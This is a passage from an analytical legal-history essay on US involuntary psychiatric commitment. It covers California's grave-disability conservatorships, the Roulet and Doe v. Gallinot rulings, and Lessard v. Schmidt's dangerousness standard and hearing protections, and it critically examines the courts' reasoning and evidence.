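The 1966 report had condemned a law that let judges confine harmless people because they seemed to need care. The LPS Act narrowed that power but kept it. A judge can no longer confine Ray merely because treatment might help him; the county must prove that his illness leaves him unable to get food, clothing or shelter. But the state still holds him for his own welfare, as a guardian would, and it can hold him on that ground for far longer than it can for being dangerous.

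The evidence for a conservatorship is also easier to produce. A 90-day petition must describe an assault, an attempt or a threat, whereas a conservatorship petition can rest on a doctor's view of how well someone would manage outside the hospital. A patient under a 90-day commitment can earn his release by harming and threatening nobody, but a conservatee who has spent a year in an institution that feeds and houses him has had little chance to show that he can feed and house himself. The county official who investigates the need for a conservatorship may also serve as the conservator, which weakens the investigation as a check.

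This gave hospitals a reason to call a difficult patient gravely disabled. A footnote in *Roulet* quotes a 1978 article by Morris, whose data gatherers had the "definite impression" that conservatorships were used to get around patients' refusal to consent to treatment. That impression cannot show how often this happened, but the structure of the Act makes the practice plausible.

### *Roulet* and the standard of proof

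Mabel Roulet was 59 and had spent about a year in Camarillo State Hospital when her conservator, the public guardian of Santa Barbara County, asked to renew the conservatorship. Hospital physicians wrote that she was too confused to plan her daily life, would waste any money on cigarettes and drinking, and refused voluntary treatment because she did not think she was mentally ill.

Roulet demanded a jury. The judge told the jurors that they needed to find only that she was more likely than not gravely disabled, and that nine of the twelve could decide. All seven justices of the California Supreme Court voted to reverse the order, but they split four to three over what the county had to show. The majority held that, under the state constitution, the county must prove grave disability beyond a reasonable doubt and the jury must be unanimous.

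Chief Justice Rose Bird based her opinion on what happens to a conservatee rather than on the label "civil". Roulet had lost her freedom and suffered a lasting stigma, and calling the purpose treatment did not change that. Bird also compared her with people whom the state called dangerous. They already had a right to a unanimous jury, even though the state needed more specific evidence to hold them and could hold them only for a shorter time. Bird reasoned that if it was easier to hold someone for grave disability, mistakes were more likely, so those cases needed at least as much protection.

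Justice William Clark agreed that the jury instruction had set the standard too low, but he preferred clear and convincing evidence, which falls between "more likely than not" and "beyond a reasonable doubt". He argued that a mistaken release could be worse than a mistaken confinement, because it might leave a sick person "to languish in the streets". He also thought the two groups were different, because the state might misuse a danger proceeding as a substitute for a criminal trial, while its only aim in a conservatorship was to help.

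Clark was right that errors in both directions do harm, and Bird wrote much less about people who lose care they need. His defense of the nine-vote jury is weaker. The state's kinder motive doesn't make a wrong decision any less serious for the person confined, who could spend a year in the hospital rather than 90 days. Clark also objected that the majority relied on material from outside the trial record, but Bird needed only the text of the Act to compare the two procedures.

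*Baber v. Superior Court (Hill)* (1980) later confirmed that the same protections apply when a conservator seeks a renewal. The California Court of Appeal's *Conservatorship of Rodney M* (1996) held that a three-quarters vote of the jury, rather than a unanimous one, is enough to find that someone is *not* gravely disabled. The vote in that case was 11 to 1. The state's standard jury instructions, CACI (2005), still required proof beyond a reasonable doubt after their 2016 revision.

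*Roulet* strengthened the trial, but many patients had already spent weeks in the hospital by then.

### *Doe v. Gallinot* and the missing hearing

On February 27, 1975, a man the courts called John Doe parked near a hospital in Santa Monica and went in to look for his girlfriend. He owned and managed apartment buildings and had a master's degree in economics. When a police officer approached him, he ran, said he did not want to die, and talked about mental telepathy. A psychiatric nurse examined him in the police car and found him "gravely disabled".

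Nobody asked whether he had food, clothing or shelter. He was wearing ordinary clothes, carried $20 and had a furnished apartment with food in it. The nurse's notes called him delusional, paranoid and possibly explosive, but those symptoms do not show that he could not feed himself. An ambulance took him to Camarillo in restraints, and doctors there gave him large, regular doses of the antipsychotic Thorazine.

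The hospital certified him on March 4. He asked for a review, though he would not sign the form, and went to court on March 7. The judge postponed the hearing to March 11 so the patient could hire his own lawyer. His public defender had asked the hospital not to sedate him heavily before the next hearing, but staff gave him Thorazine four times the day before. The judge granted his petition, and he left on March 12.

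Doe got his hearing because he asked for one. In 1979, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California rejected his argument that the phrase "gravely disabled" was unconstitutionally vague, but agreed that the Constitution did not allow the state to leave it to patients to request a hearing. Camarillo's medical director estimated that about a quarter of certified patients did not understand the explanation of their right to review. In Los Angeles County, patients filed about 1,750 petitions in 1975, and nearly half won release at the hearing or before it.

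That last figure shows that certification often failed when challenged. It doesn't show that half of all certified patients should have been free, because the people with the best cases may have been the most likely to challenge certification. It also doesn't show how many others had good cases but were too sedated, frightened or confused to bring them.

The state appealed, arguing that patients already had a good remedy and that psychiatrists would spend hours testifying instead of treating people. The Ninth Circuit rejected both arguments in *Doe v. Gallinot* (1981). It said the remedy was "illusory" if many patients could not realistically use it, and that the hearing did not have to be a trial. An independent person, who could be on the hospital's own staff, only had to check whether there was probable cause to hold the patient. The hearing had to be held by the seventh day of confinement.

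Under the original Act, Ray could have spent 17 days in the hospital without anyone outside its treatment team reviewing his case. *Gallinot* entitled him to a hearing within a week, even if he didn't know how to ask for one. The injunction bound state officials, but the Ninth Circuit left open whether a county hospital could relitigate the issue. The ruling also covered only people certified as gravely disabled, so if the hospital held Carol solely as a danger to herself, she would still have to ask for a judge to review her case.

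## Lessard v. Schmidt: the case and the new ground for confinement

In the fall of 1971, two years after California's Act took effect, a Wisconsin judge could still commit anyone who was mentally ill and "a proper subject for custody and treatment". On October 29, two police officers picked up Alberta Lessard in front of her home in West Allis, near Milwaukee, after a report that she had tried to kill herself. They took her to the county's Mental Health Center and filled out a form headed "Emergency Detention for Mental Observation", and the center kept her.

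### Twenty-six days

According to Sprecher, the same officers went before Christ Seraphim, a Milwaukee County judge, on November 1 and repeated what they had written on the form. Seraphim heard nobody else and authorized another ten days of detention. On November 4 the center's director, George Currier, told Seraphim that Lessard had schizophrenia and recommended permanent commitment. Seraphim ordered two physicians to examine her and signed a second ten-day detention order, which he extended on November 12. Nobody told Lessard, or anyone who might have acted for her, about any of these proceedings.

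She met Seraphim once in that time, on November 5, when he interviewed her at the center without warning. He told her that two doctors would examine her and that he would appoint a guardian for the case, and he asked whether she wanted her own doctor to see her. She said she had no doctor.

Lessard found lawyers herself, through Milwaukee Legal Services, on November 9 or 10, and they filed suit in federal court on November 12. At two in the afternoon on November 15, she learned that her commitment hearing would begin at 8:30 the next morning. The notice gave only the date, time and place. Seraphim postponed the hearing to November 24 so that her lawyer could appear, and refused to let her go home in the meantime. Sprecher counted 16 days before she had any hearing and 26 before she had a full one, although his own dates make the first figure 18.

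On November 24 one of the officers and three physicians testified. All the evidence of a suicide attempt was hearsay, with witnesses repeating what others had said. Kevin Kennedy, a staff psychiatrist, testified that Lessard had no suicidal tendencies that day and that he knew of no plans she had to harm anyone else. She offered to get treatment as an outpatient if she could go home. Seraphim refused without giving a reason and committed her for 30 days, saying only that he was "finding that she is mentally ill".

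The transcript gives some idea of how he reached that finding. He thought he needed only "probable cause" to believe she was ill, the standard for an arrest. He mentioned a conviction for making telephone calls to Marquette University, but the record contained nothing about one. He also said he relied on the doctors' conclusions about who needed to be in the hospital. The only other evidence concerned Lessard's belief that Communists had infiltrated the National Education Association, a teachers' organization. Sprecher pointed out that other people believed this too, and nobody seemed to have accused them of being mentally ill.

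The hospital sent her home on "parole" three days later, but Seraphim's order stayed in force through monthly renewals. While it lasted, Wisconsin law presumed her incompetent, and the hospital could summarily take her back during the first year if leaving her at large became "unsafe or improper".

Wisconsin law allowed much longer delays than hers. Officials could hold a person for five days in an emergency, then for ten more, then for another 30, which could be extended to 90. If the patient asked for a jury, the state could hold them for 40 more. In total, a person could spend 145 days in detention without a hearing.

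Lessard's lawyers therefore sued on behalf of every adult Wisconsin was holding under its commitment law. In December, federal district judge John Reynolds denied her temporary relief but agreed that the case needed a panel of three judges, which federal law then required for suits to block a state statute. Reynolds, another district judge and federal appeals judge Sprecher decided the case on October 18, 1972.

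### Good intentions and weak procedure

Sprecher started from a person's freedom to go about his or her affairs. A state could take this freedom away only if society had a "compelling interest" in doing so, which in constitutional law means a reason of the greatest importance. In a footnote he quoted John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, which says that each person is the proper guardian of his own health, including his mental health. But Mill applied his principle only to people whose faculties were mature, so the quotation does not settle what a state may do when illness has impaired a person's faculties.

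The traditional defense of loose procedure was that commitment was civil and meant to help. Sprecher thought *In re Gault* should have ended that argument. In that 1967 case, the U.S. Supreme Court gave children in delinquency hearings many of the rights of criminal defendants, even though juvenile proceedings were also supposed to be civil and meant to help. The justices had worried a year earlier, in *Kent v. United States*, that a child might get "the worst of both worlds", with neither an adult's protections nor the promised care. Sprecher thought few people who knew the state mental hospitals would doubt that the same was true of their patients.

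The comparison with children works well for what both groups stand to lose, but less well for what the hearing has to decide. A juvenile court decides whether a child did something, which witnesses can often settle. A commitment court must also judge a person's condition and what he is likely to do next, and lawyers and rules of evidence may not make those judgments much more reliable.

Sprecher found only one Supreme Court case that might support a broad distinction between civil and criminal confinement. In *Robinson v. California* (1962), the justices struck down a law that made drug addiction a crime and remarked in passing that a state might confine mentally ill people for compulsory treatment. Sprecher answered that this remark did not establish what a state had to prove before it confined a particular person.

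### Whether treatment made up for the loss

Some lawyers defended the weaker protections for committed patients with a newer argument, that the Constitution gave these patients a right to treatment in exchange. Sprecher replied that a hospital should not treat people against their will until the state had shown, by proper procedure, that it could hold them. He also doubted that the treatment did much good. He cited psychiatric findings that few people recovered from long-term paranoid schizophrenia, Lessard's diagnosis, and Senate testimony that long hospital stays, especially forced ones, could make symptoms worse.

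His point about procedure holds even if hospitals help patients a great deal, because the state still needs a hearing to find out whether a person belongs in one. His evidence about treatment is weaker. Someone who will never fully recover may still improve. Sherman Kieffer of St. Elizabeths Hospital in Washington, one of the Senate witnesses, said that most mental illness responds better when doctors detect it early and the patient keeps his ties to family, job and community. That is a good argument against long stays in distant hospitals, but it is also an argument for early treatment, which becomes harder to give if doctors must wait for a dangerous act.

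The Treatment Advocacy Center, an advocacy group, criticizes this part of the opinion in its summary of the case. It argues that the judges alternated between saying that mental illness could not be treated and saying that hospital treatment did harm, and that they ignored the possibility that illness had already taken away some of the patient's freedom and that treatment could restore it. This is a strong objection to a rule that only dangerous people may be committed, since the case for that rule depends partly on how much commitment helps people who are not dangerous. It is a much weaker objection to prompt hearings, and the group concedes that the old statutes were too vague and lacked procedural protections.

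### What a patient lost

Sprecher then argued that a committed person had at least as much to lose as someone accused of a crime. A person found "insane" in Wisconsin could not vote or marry, and anyone who voted despite being disqualified risked a fine or up to three years in prison.

The stigma of commitment could last longer than the hospital stay. The opinion came out a few months after Senator Thomas Eagleton gave up the Democratic nomination for vice president because the public had learned of his psychiatric treatment. Sprecher mentioned the episode without naming Eagleton. He also quoted Bruce Ennis, a civil liberties lawyer, who had told the Senate that in the job market "it is better to be an ex-felon than ex-patient". Ennis was an advocate, and the opinion gives no employment figures to support his claim, but former patients did have trouble finding work and housing.

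Many of these losses did not come from compulsory commitment itself, since Wisconsin also presumed voluntary patients incompetent and Eagleton had entered the hospital by choice. A legislature could also restore most of the legal rights without changing the grounds for commitment. California had already restored them for many patients when it ended automatic incompetence. Even then, a committed person would be locked up, and *Gault* had treated the loss of liberty as serious enough to require strong safeguards.

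In 1966, Wisconsin also had 319.8 people in its state hospitals for every 100,000 residents, the fifth-highest rate in the country. The national average was 237.9. In 1965, Wisconsin ranked 46th among the states in physicians per patient.

### The death rates

In the opinion, Sprecher cited data compiled in 1966 showing that 91.8 of every 1,000 resident mental patients in the United States died each year, compared with 9.5 of every 1,000 people in the general population. In Wisconsin the figures were 85.1 and 9.7. He took the figures to mean that a committed person had "a much greater chance of dying than if he were left at large".

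The figures do not show that living in a state hospital raised the risk of death, because nobody had adjusted them for age. State hospitals held many old people, who die at much higher rates wherever they live. Suppose that 4 of every 1,000 people under 65 and 60 of every 1,000 people over 65 die each year. A town where a tenth of the people are over 65 would have a death rate of 9.6 per 1,000. A hospital where half the patients are over 65 would have a rate of 32 per 1,000, more than three times as high, even if living there had no effect on anyone's risk of dying.

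This invented hospital's rate is still far below 91.8, so age alone may not explain the whole gap. But the patients were also not typical of people their age, because families often turned to a state hospital when an old person became confused or frail. Many of these people would have died soon anyway. To find out whether commitment itself raised the risk of death, researchers would have to compare patients with equally sick people of the same age who were not committed.

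Sprecher acknowledged that older patients might account for part of the difference. He attributed some of the rest to a shortage of doctors, saying that mental hospitals had fewer doctors per person than the general population did. This can't be right for Wisconsin, where the hospitals had one physician for every 175 patients, a much higher ratio than in an ordinary town. The hospitals still had too few doctors for their patients' needs by the American Psychiatric Association's standards. Poor care may well have caused some of the deaths, but we can't tell how many from these death rates.

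### How danger entered the statute

Lessard's lawyers argued that the phrase "a proper subject for custody and treatment" was unconstitutionally vague. The judges avoided ruling on this by interpreting the statute more narrowly. Wisconsin defined mental illness as a disease serious enough that the person needed care and treatment, either for "his own welfare" or for the welfare of others or the community. This looks like a need-for-treatment standard and doesn't mention danger, but Sprecher interpreted it to require danger, relying on a Supreme Court opinion from seven months earlier.

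*Humphrey v. Cady* (Marshall, 1972) concerned a different Wisconsin law, the Sex Crimes Act. Donald Humphrey had been convicted of contributing to the delinquency of a minor, a misdemeanor with a one-year maximum sentence. Instead of sentencing him, the court committed him under the Act to a "sex deviate facility" inside the state prison. When the year ended, a judge renewed his commitment for five more years, and the Act allowed further renewals without limit. Humphrey argued that this was in effect a civil commitment, and that he should have had the jury that Wisconsin offered other people facing commitment. The Supreme Court did not rule on his claims but found them substantial enough for a hearing in the lower court.

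In comparing the two laws, Marshall wrote that Wisconsin's ordinary commitment statute required more than a medical judgment that a person was ill and treatable. It also required a "social and legal judgment" that the person's potential for harming himself or others was "great enough to justify such a massive curtailment of liberty". A jury mattered because it brought the community's values into that second judgment.

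This comment was dictum, which lower courts do not have to follow. Marshall added that most if not all states with similar laws had the same requirement. But later that year, in *Jackson v. Indiana*, the Court cited the survey in which at least 24 states allowed commitment based on a need for care.

Sprecher treated Marshall's description as the meaning of the Wisconsin statute and then made it stricter. He reasoned that the words "great enough" called for weighing the danger against the loss of liberty, and concluded that the state had to prove an "extreme likelihood" that the person, unless confined, would do "immediate harm" to himself or someone else. Marshall had not specified how likely the harm had to be, or how soon. If a judge weighed harm against liberty, a one-in-five chance that a man would kill his children might justify a greater loss of liberty than a near certainty that he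 would punch someone, but Sprecher's formula requires a very high probability in both cases.

He also thought courts should always be suspicious of confinement based on a prediction, so he required a finding of danger to rest on a "recent overt act, attempt or threat to do substantial harm" to the person himself or to someone else.

The state therefore had to show that a mentally ill person had recently done, attempted or threatened serious harm, and that he was extremely likely to do harm very soon. A man who attacked his brother last week but is no longer a threat does not meet the test, and neither does a man who has not yet done or threatened anything, even if his doctors are sure he will turn violent tomorrow. A serious threat can be enough evidence even if the person never acted on it. The opinion does not define "recent", "substantial" or "extreme", so trial judges had to decide whether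 an attack two months earlier was recent.

Under this test, Wisconsin could commit Carol, who swallowed the pills, as long as she was still about to try again. It could not commit Ray, who fears poisoned food but has neither harmed nor threatened anyone. California could hold him as gravely disabled, but the Wisconsin judges created no similar ground. Lessard herself did not meet the test on November 24, because her only reported suicide attempt was 26 days old, the evidence for it was hearsay, and a hospital psychiatrist had testified that she was not suicidal.

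It is unclear whether the danger requirement rests on the statute or the Constitution. The judges interpreted the statute as already requiring danger, but their conclusion listed as a constitutional defect that Wisconsin allowed commitment without proof beyond a reasonable doubt that the patient was dangerous. They probably thought the Constitution required danger too. But a state whose law explicitly allowed commitment for treatment could argue that they had never ruled on such a law.

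The court required anyone recommending full-time hospitalization, even for a dangerous person, to prove what less restrictive alternatives existed, which of them they had investigated, and why those would not work. Sprecher's examples included outpatient treatment, hospital care only by day or only by night, a nursing home, visits from home health aides, and the custody of a friend or relative. Lessard had offered to accept outpatient treatment, and nothing in the record suggested that Seraphim had considered it.

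### The patient who cannot decide

Sprecher defended the danger requirement by comparing mental illness with physical illness. People with physical illnesses can refuse hospitalization, and he thought mentally ill people should have the same choice. He made an exception for cases where the state could prove that a person was "unable to make a decision about hospitalization because of the nature of his illness".

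Read by itself, this exception would let Wisconsin commit Ray without proving that he was dangerous, if the state proved that his fear of poison or some other symptom left him unable to make a decision about the hospital. This would keep a limited form of *parens patriae*, based on the patient's inability to choose as well as the good that treatment might do him. But the passage is part of an argument that danger is necessary, and the holding that follows requires danger without mentioning any exception.

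At least one Milwaukee judge thought the decision prevented courts from hospitalizing people like Ray. The Treatment Advocacy Center quotes his protest that courts could no longer hospitalize someone who was not dangerous but could not make decisions about urgently needed care. He called such results "preposterous and barbarous" and said he would not overturn a centuries-old doctrine on his own initiative.

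The judge had found the weakest part of the opinion. Sprecher argued that refusing treatment was often the rational choice, because going to a mental hospital brought stigma, interrupted work and family life, and might be hard to undo. Those costs are a good reason to respect the decision of someone who can weigh them, but they don't justify leaving someone untreated when illness prevents him from weighing them.

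Sprecher also argued that mental illness had no firm definition. He quoted a 1968 law review article by Livermore and others, who wrote that a diagnostician could "shoehorn" almost anyone into being mentally ill. Doctors could stretch a test of decision-making ability in the same way, and requiring an act or a threat does give a court something more concrete to examine. But this requirement harms people who are plainly unable to decide and have not threatened anyone, and the opinion does not explain why that harm is justified.

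### Danger to oneself

The main test is the same for harm to oneself and harm to others, but Sprecher distinguished them in footnote 24. He wrote that even a serious attempt to harm oneself did not justify commitment unless the person was also mentally ill and, at the time of the hearing, in immediate danger of doing himself further harm. He thought society's reasons for detaining people who might hurt others did not necessarily apply to people who might hurt themselves. He pointed to California's recent law, which allowed much shorter confinement for suicidal patients like Carol than for people who threatened others.

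He also rejected the idea that an attempt at suicide is always irrational. If it were, he argued, nobody could be punished for murder, yet the law has always accepted that people can rationally decide to kill someone else. The analogy is poor, because someone could think that every suicide attempt comes from a disordered mind and that many murderers act rationally. And even if some attempts are rational, others come from an illness that will pass, and nothing in the footnote helps judges tell them apart.

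Requiring danger on the day of the hearing also creates a practical difficulty. By then a suicidal patient may have spent up to two weeks on a ward where staff watch her and keep pills away from her. If she seems calm, she may have recovered, or she may be calm only because she is on the ward. The state has to prove that she would be in immediate danger if released, and a doctor who is unsure can't honestly say that she would be.

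### Vacated twice, reinstated in 1976

The judges gave Wisconsin 90 days to review its patients' cases instead of ordering their immediate release. They acknowledged that some patients belonged in the hospital. The state could release a patient, accept him as a voluntary patient, or seek a new commitment at a hearing that followed the court's rules.

The opinion did not make clear exactly what officials had to do. About six months after it was issued, Lessard's lawyers complained of many instances of "noncompliance". In July 1973 both sides asked the judges to clarify their holdings, but the judges took no action. When they finally entered a judgment, they said only that it was "in accordance with the Opinion".

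The state appealed. On January 14, 1974, in *Schmidt v. Lessard*, the U.S. Supreme Court vacated (canceled) the judgment and sent the case back because the injunction was too vague. A federal rule requires an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids, because a person who disobeys can be punished for contempt. The lower court had told Wisconsin only to stop enforcing "the present Wisconsin scheme". The Supreme Court added that it could not judge whether the ruling was correct without knowing exactly what it covered. Justice William Douglas dissented without giving reasons.

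In August 1974 the three judges issued a much more specific *Order of Judgment*, which declared Lessard's commitment invalid and set out the rights of everyone facing commitment in Wisconsin. The state now had to prove "imminent dangerousness to self or others", based "at minimum" on a recent act, attempt or threat to do substantial harm. The order dropped the words "extreme likelihood" and "overt", but it still did not specify how recent an act had to be, and it contained no exception for a person who could not decide about hospital care.

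The Supreme Court vacated this judgment as well, in 1975, and told the judges to reconsider the case in light of *Huffman v. Pursue*, a new decision about when federal courts should stay out of state cases. In *Younger v. Harris* (1971), the Court had told federal courts not to interfere with pending state criminal prosecutions. *Huffman* extended this to civil cases in which the state was a party and which were "both in aid of and closely related to criminal statutes". If commitment cases fit that description, Lessard might have had to take her constitutional claims to the Wisconsin courts.

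On May 28, 1976, Sprecher explained why they did not apply. Wisconsin's commitment law existed to provide care and treatment, and it did not require that a person had committed a crime. He wrote that Lessard might have been a danger to herself but was in no way a danger to society. He also doubted that she could have raised her claims properly in a commitment hearing. It was unclear whether Wisconsin allowed appeals from these hearings, and the state's highest court had told trial judges not to strike down a statute unless they were convinced beyond a reasonable doubt that it was unconstitutional.

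In 1976 Sprecher wrote that the statute did not require a showing that the patient was "a danger to society", although in 1972 he had read it to require danger to oneself or others. The two statements are compatible if danger to oneself is enough. But his 1976 reliance on the law's purpose of providing care is harder to reconcile with his 1972 refusal to let a need for care justify commitment on its own.

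The judges reinstated their judgment after the Supreme Court had vacated it twice without ruling on whether the Constitution required danger or a recent overt act for commitment. Later courts usually cite the case as vacated "on other grounds". Judges elsewhere were free to disagree, and in *United States ex rel. Mathew v. Nelson* (1978) the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois upheld a commitment law that did not require proof of a recent overt act.

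## The hearing: notice, lawyers, silence and proof

The *Lessard* judges changed the hearing as well as the test for commitment, because a judge could apply the new test of danger in a five-minute hearing and learn very little about the patient. They took most of the new rules from cases about children accused of crimes.

### What the judges borrowed from juvenile law

In 1964 an Arizona judge sent 15-year-old Gerald Gault to a state reform school, potentially until he was 21, over an obscene telephone call. An adult who made the same call risked at most a $50 fine or two months in jail. The Supreme Court ruled for Gault in *In re Gault*, holding that children facing confinement must have proper notice, a lawyer, the chance to question witnesses and the right to stay silent. In *In re Winship* (1970), the case of a 12-year-old accused of taking $112 from a purse, the Court also required proof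 beyond a reasonable doubt.

In both cases the justices cared more about what the child could lose than about whether the state called the proceeding civil. Sprecher thought mental patients could lose even more. The *Winship* justices had acknowledged that a delinquency finding left a child's civil rights intact and that the proceedings were confidential. A committed patient in Wisconsin lost many of those rights and could not count on confidentiality.

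### Notice that a patient can use

Lessard received notice 18 hours before her hearing. State law let the judge withhold the names of the people who had applied to commit her. He could also skip notice if he thought it would be "injurious or without advantage" to the patient. A patient who doesn't know the accusation, or who will support it, cannot find witnesses to answer it.

Following *Gault*, Sprecher required notice early enough for the patient to prepare. The notice had to explain why the state was holding the patient, what the state would have to prove, and that the patient could ask for a jury. It also had to name the examining doctors and everyone else who would testify for commitment, and summarize what each would say.

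Doctors had long worried that such a notice could harm a sick person. Sprecher answered that nobody had yet shown that the person needed a hospital, so the state could not assume he was too ill to be told. That is a good answer for someone already on a ward, but it does less to address the notice's effect on witnesses. A wife who knows her husband will read a summary of her testimony may decide not to testify.

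Some courts elsewhere required less. In January 1972 New York's highest court, in an opinion by Chief Judge Fuld (1972), upheld a law that allowed hospitalization without prior notice or a judicial hearing. New York did require notice at later stages. *Project Release v. Prevost*, a 1982 federal decision that also upheld the state's system, describes the rules for a voluntary patient who asked to leave. A hospital that wanted to keep him had 72 hours to release him or apply to a court. If it applied, it had to tell him and the state's legal service for patients at once. He could then demand a hearing within three days.

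### A first hearing within 48 hours

Wisconsin had allowed up to 145 days of detention without a hearing. The last 40 days applied only to patients who asked for a jury, so using one of the law's main protections could mean a longer wait.

Sprecher relied on *Boddie v. Connecticut* (1971), where the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state takes away a significant property interest. He reasoned that liberty deserved at least as much protection. Applied strictly, this rule would require a hearing before the police could detain a man about to jump off a bridge. Sprecher therefore made an exception for people who threaten violence to themselves or others. The state could hold them only for as long as it took to arrange a hearing before a neutral judge, and for no more than 48 hours.

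At this first hearing, the judge decides only whether there is probable cause to believe that the patient meets the test for commitment. The patient must be present, and the family must have notice. Sprecher added that the hearing is unconstitutional if the patient has no lawyer or is too heavily medicated to take part.

He did not explain why he chose 48 hours rather than 24 or 96. After two days a psychiatrist may know little more than the police reported, and alcohol or drugs may still be affecting the patient. But probable cause is a low standard, and a doctor who needs more time can explain why to the judge. *Judicial Probable Cause Determinations After County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (Perkins and Jamieson, 1995) describes the Supreme Court's later choice of the same period for people arrested without a warrant. The limit for arrests includes weekends, although a judge can review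 an arrest without the suspect or a lawyer present.

Other courts allowed much longer waits. In *Logan v. Arafeh*, also decided in 1972, three federal judges upheld a Connecticut procedure under which a patient could wait up to 45 days. Quimbee's case summary *Roy Kirk French, III v. The Honorable A. Eugene Blackburn* describes a challenge to North Carolina's law, which required a probable-cause hearing within 10 days. French's mother had petitioned to have him committed, and a judge and a doctor agreed on the same day that he was an imminent danger. He went home nine days later because he was not an imminent danger. The federal court upheld that law too.

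Wisconsin's statute still requires the first hearing. *Constitutional Issues*, by Purtell, a lawyer in the state public defender's office, traces that requirement directly to *Lessard*. The hearing must now be held within 72 hours, not counting weekends and holidays.

### A full hearing within two weeks

Probable cause justified holding someone only briefly. Sprecher required a full hearing within 10 to 14 days, which he thought gave doctors time to examine the patient and lawyers time to prepare. He thought psychiatrists could do their examinations in the first two or three days, since Lessard's examinations had taken only 10 or 15 minutes each. If a hospital had too few staff to examine a patient within two weeks, he doubted that it was helping the patient much.

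He supported this with Senate testimony from David Vail, the medical director of Minnesota's public welfare department. Vail said that a murder defendant who pleaded insanity could expect a very thorough examination, but an ordinary citizen facing commitment would be lucky to get 15 minutes with two general practitioners.

A deadline does not make examinations better, though, and it may force a decision while a patient is still at his worst. Someone who would have recovered in three weeks might get a long commitment on day 14, when under a slower system the hospital might have sent him home before the hearing. Sprecher would presumably answer that the hospital can release a committed patient as soon as he recovers. Wisconsin hospitals could do that, but the patient would already have a commitment on his record.

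### A lawyer or a guardian

Wisconsin's commitment statute did not give patients a right to a lawyer. A judge could appoint a guardian ad litem, an attorney who looks after someone's interests in a single case. Seraphim appointed Daniel Noonan for Lessard a week after the police picked her up. When Seraphim postponed her hearing and she objected to staying in the hospital, Noonan told her, "If he says ten days you are stuck with it," and did not ask for her release or for an earlier date.

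Dix (1967), in *Hospitalization of the Mentally Ill in Wisconsin*, found that in almost every case with a guardian, the guardian decided for himself what would be best for the patient and worked to bring it about, largely regardless of what the patient wanted.

Sprecher held that patients needed a lawyer who would argue their side. He relied on *Heryford v. Parker* (1968), in which a federal appeals court had applied *Gault* to the commitment of people with intellectual disabilities. That court held that a person who might lose his liberty needed a lawyer "at every step of the proceedings", whatever the state called them. Under *Lessard*, the lawyer had to have time to prepare before the first hearing and had to see every report to be used at the commitment hearing. If the patient could not afford a lawyer, the state had to provide one.

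The lawyer also helps the patient decide whether to ask for a jury, which could change the outcome. In 1947 there was an attempt to abolish juries in Wisconsin commitment cases, after a legislative committee complained that juries too often refused to commit people whom doctors wanted in the hospital.

The judge can already hear from doctors and relatives who think the patient should stay. If the patient's own lawyer agrees with them, there may be nobody to test what they say. That is a reason for the lawyer to argue the patient's side, even though a good advocate may win freedom for someone who badly needs care. The harder case is a patient who cannot say what he wants, or who wants something different each day. Sprecher did not explain what an advocate should do for him.

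Wisconsin later used both kinds of lawyer in guardianship cases. Under the law in force in 2003, a judge always had to appoint an attorney as guardian ad litem for a person said to be incompetent. The judge also had to provide full legal counsel if the person asked for it at least 72 hours before the hearing, or if anyone said the person opposed the guardianship.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether people facing ordinary civil commitment have a constitutional right to a lawyer. In *Vitek v. Jones* (1980), which concerned prisoners transferred to mental hospitals, four justices would have required a lawyer. Justice Lewis Powell, whose vote decided the point, thought another qualified and independent helper could be enough.

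### What Gupta's 55 cases can prove

Sprecher cited Gupta's New York study to show that advocates mattered. Of the 18 patients whose lawyers sought release, 12 got out, compared with only one of the other 37. Judges ordered seven of the 12 releases, and psychiatrists released the other five patients during adjournments. Even the six patients whose lawyers sought release but failed to win it received limited terms, four of less than three months and two of six months.

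Kumasaka and Gupta (1972), in *Lawyers and Psychiatrists in the Court*, probably describe the same patients. They collected records of 60 hearings for 55 patients at Bellevue Hospital in Manhattan over nine months. Every patient had asked for a hearing after two psychiatrists recommended a longer stay. The hearings averaged 16.4 minutes. State-employed lawyers who specialized in these cases represented or assisted the patients. Their service also gave the court a report on each patient, based on hospital records and its own inquiries.

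This makes it hard to tell whether the lawyers caused the releases. They could learn much about a patient before deciding what to ask for. Even if judges and doctors would have released the same people whatever the lawyers did, lawyers who could spot the patients likely to be released would fight for them and a few doubtful ones, which could produce exactly the figures Gupta found. The five releases by psychiatrists are also ambiguous, because a lawyer may have won the extra time in which the patient recovered, or the patient may have been about to go home anyway.

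Ten of the lawyers in the study agreed with the psychiatrists that their clients should be in the hospital, and all ten clients were committed. This shows how poor a patient's chances were without an advocate, but not how many more patients an advocate would free. Measuring that would require randomly assigning some lawyers to fight for release and others to follow the usual practice.

### The right to say nothing to the psychiatrist

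In a commitment case, much of the state's evidence comes from the psychiatric interview. A patient may talk freely to a doctor because he thinks the doctor is there to help, and then hear his words repeated in court as grounds for confining him.

*Gault* had held that the privilege against self-incrimination depends on whether a statement could lead to someone losing his liberty, not on the type of proceeding. Sprecher followed this reasoning, but he thought the result would be "ludicrous" if a seriously ill person missed treatment that was actually available because a lawyer had told him to keep quiet.

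Sprecher compromised by requiring a warning before the interview. Both the lawyer and the psychiatrist must tell the patient that the doctor is examining his mental condition, that what he says may be used to commit him, and that he does not have to talk. If he then talks willingly, the state can use what he says. The lawyer does not have to be in the room, because a lawyer's presence might ruin the interview, but Sprecher suggested that the state could record it instead.

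He expected most patients to talk anyway, and thought fair treatment might even help them recover. A hospital psychiatrist had testified that Lessard improved while she was dealing with judges and lawyers as well as hospital staff. But the psychiatrist was describing only one patient, and did not say that the legal proceedings had caused her improvement.

The warning is least useful to the people who are most ill. A man who believes that his doctor works for the CIA may hear it as a threat or not understand it at all. Sprecher addressed this in a footnote, which lets the state presume that a patient understands a simple explanation. If it turns out that his illness kept him from understanding, the state can still use his statements, though it must also prove that he is dangerous.

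The Supreme Court later rejected the reasoning behind this rule. In *Allen v. Illinois* (1986), it held by five votes to four that the privilege against self-incrimination did not apply to proceedings to confine "sexually dangerous" people, because those proceedings were civil. Allen's case began with a criminal charge, so patients who face no charge have an even weaker claim to the privilege. States can still require a warning by statute, as Wisconsin's guardianship law did in 2003.

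### Secondhand evidence

Sprecher found hearsay an easier question. It made up all the evidence of Lessard's suicide attempt, but Wisconsin hardly defended its use and conceded that courts should prevent it "wherever possible" in any legal proceeding. A patient cannot cross-examine someone who is not in court, and Sprecher saw no reason why an absent witness would be more reliable in a commitment case than in any other. He ruled that the ordinary rules of evidence applied, along with their exceptions.

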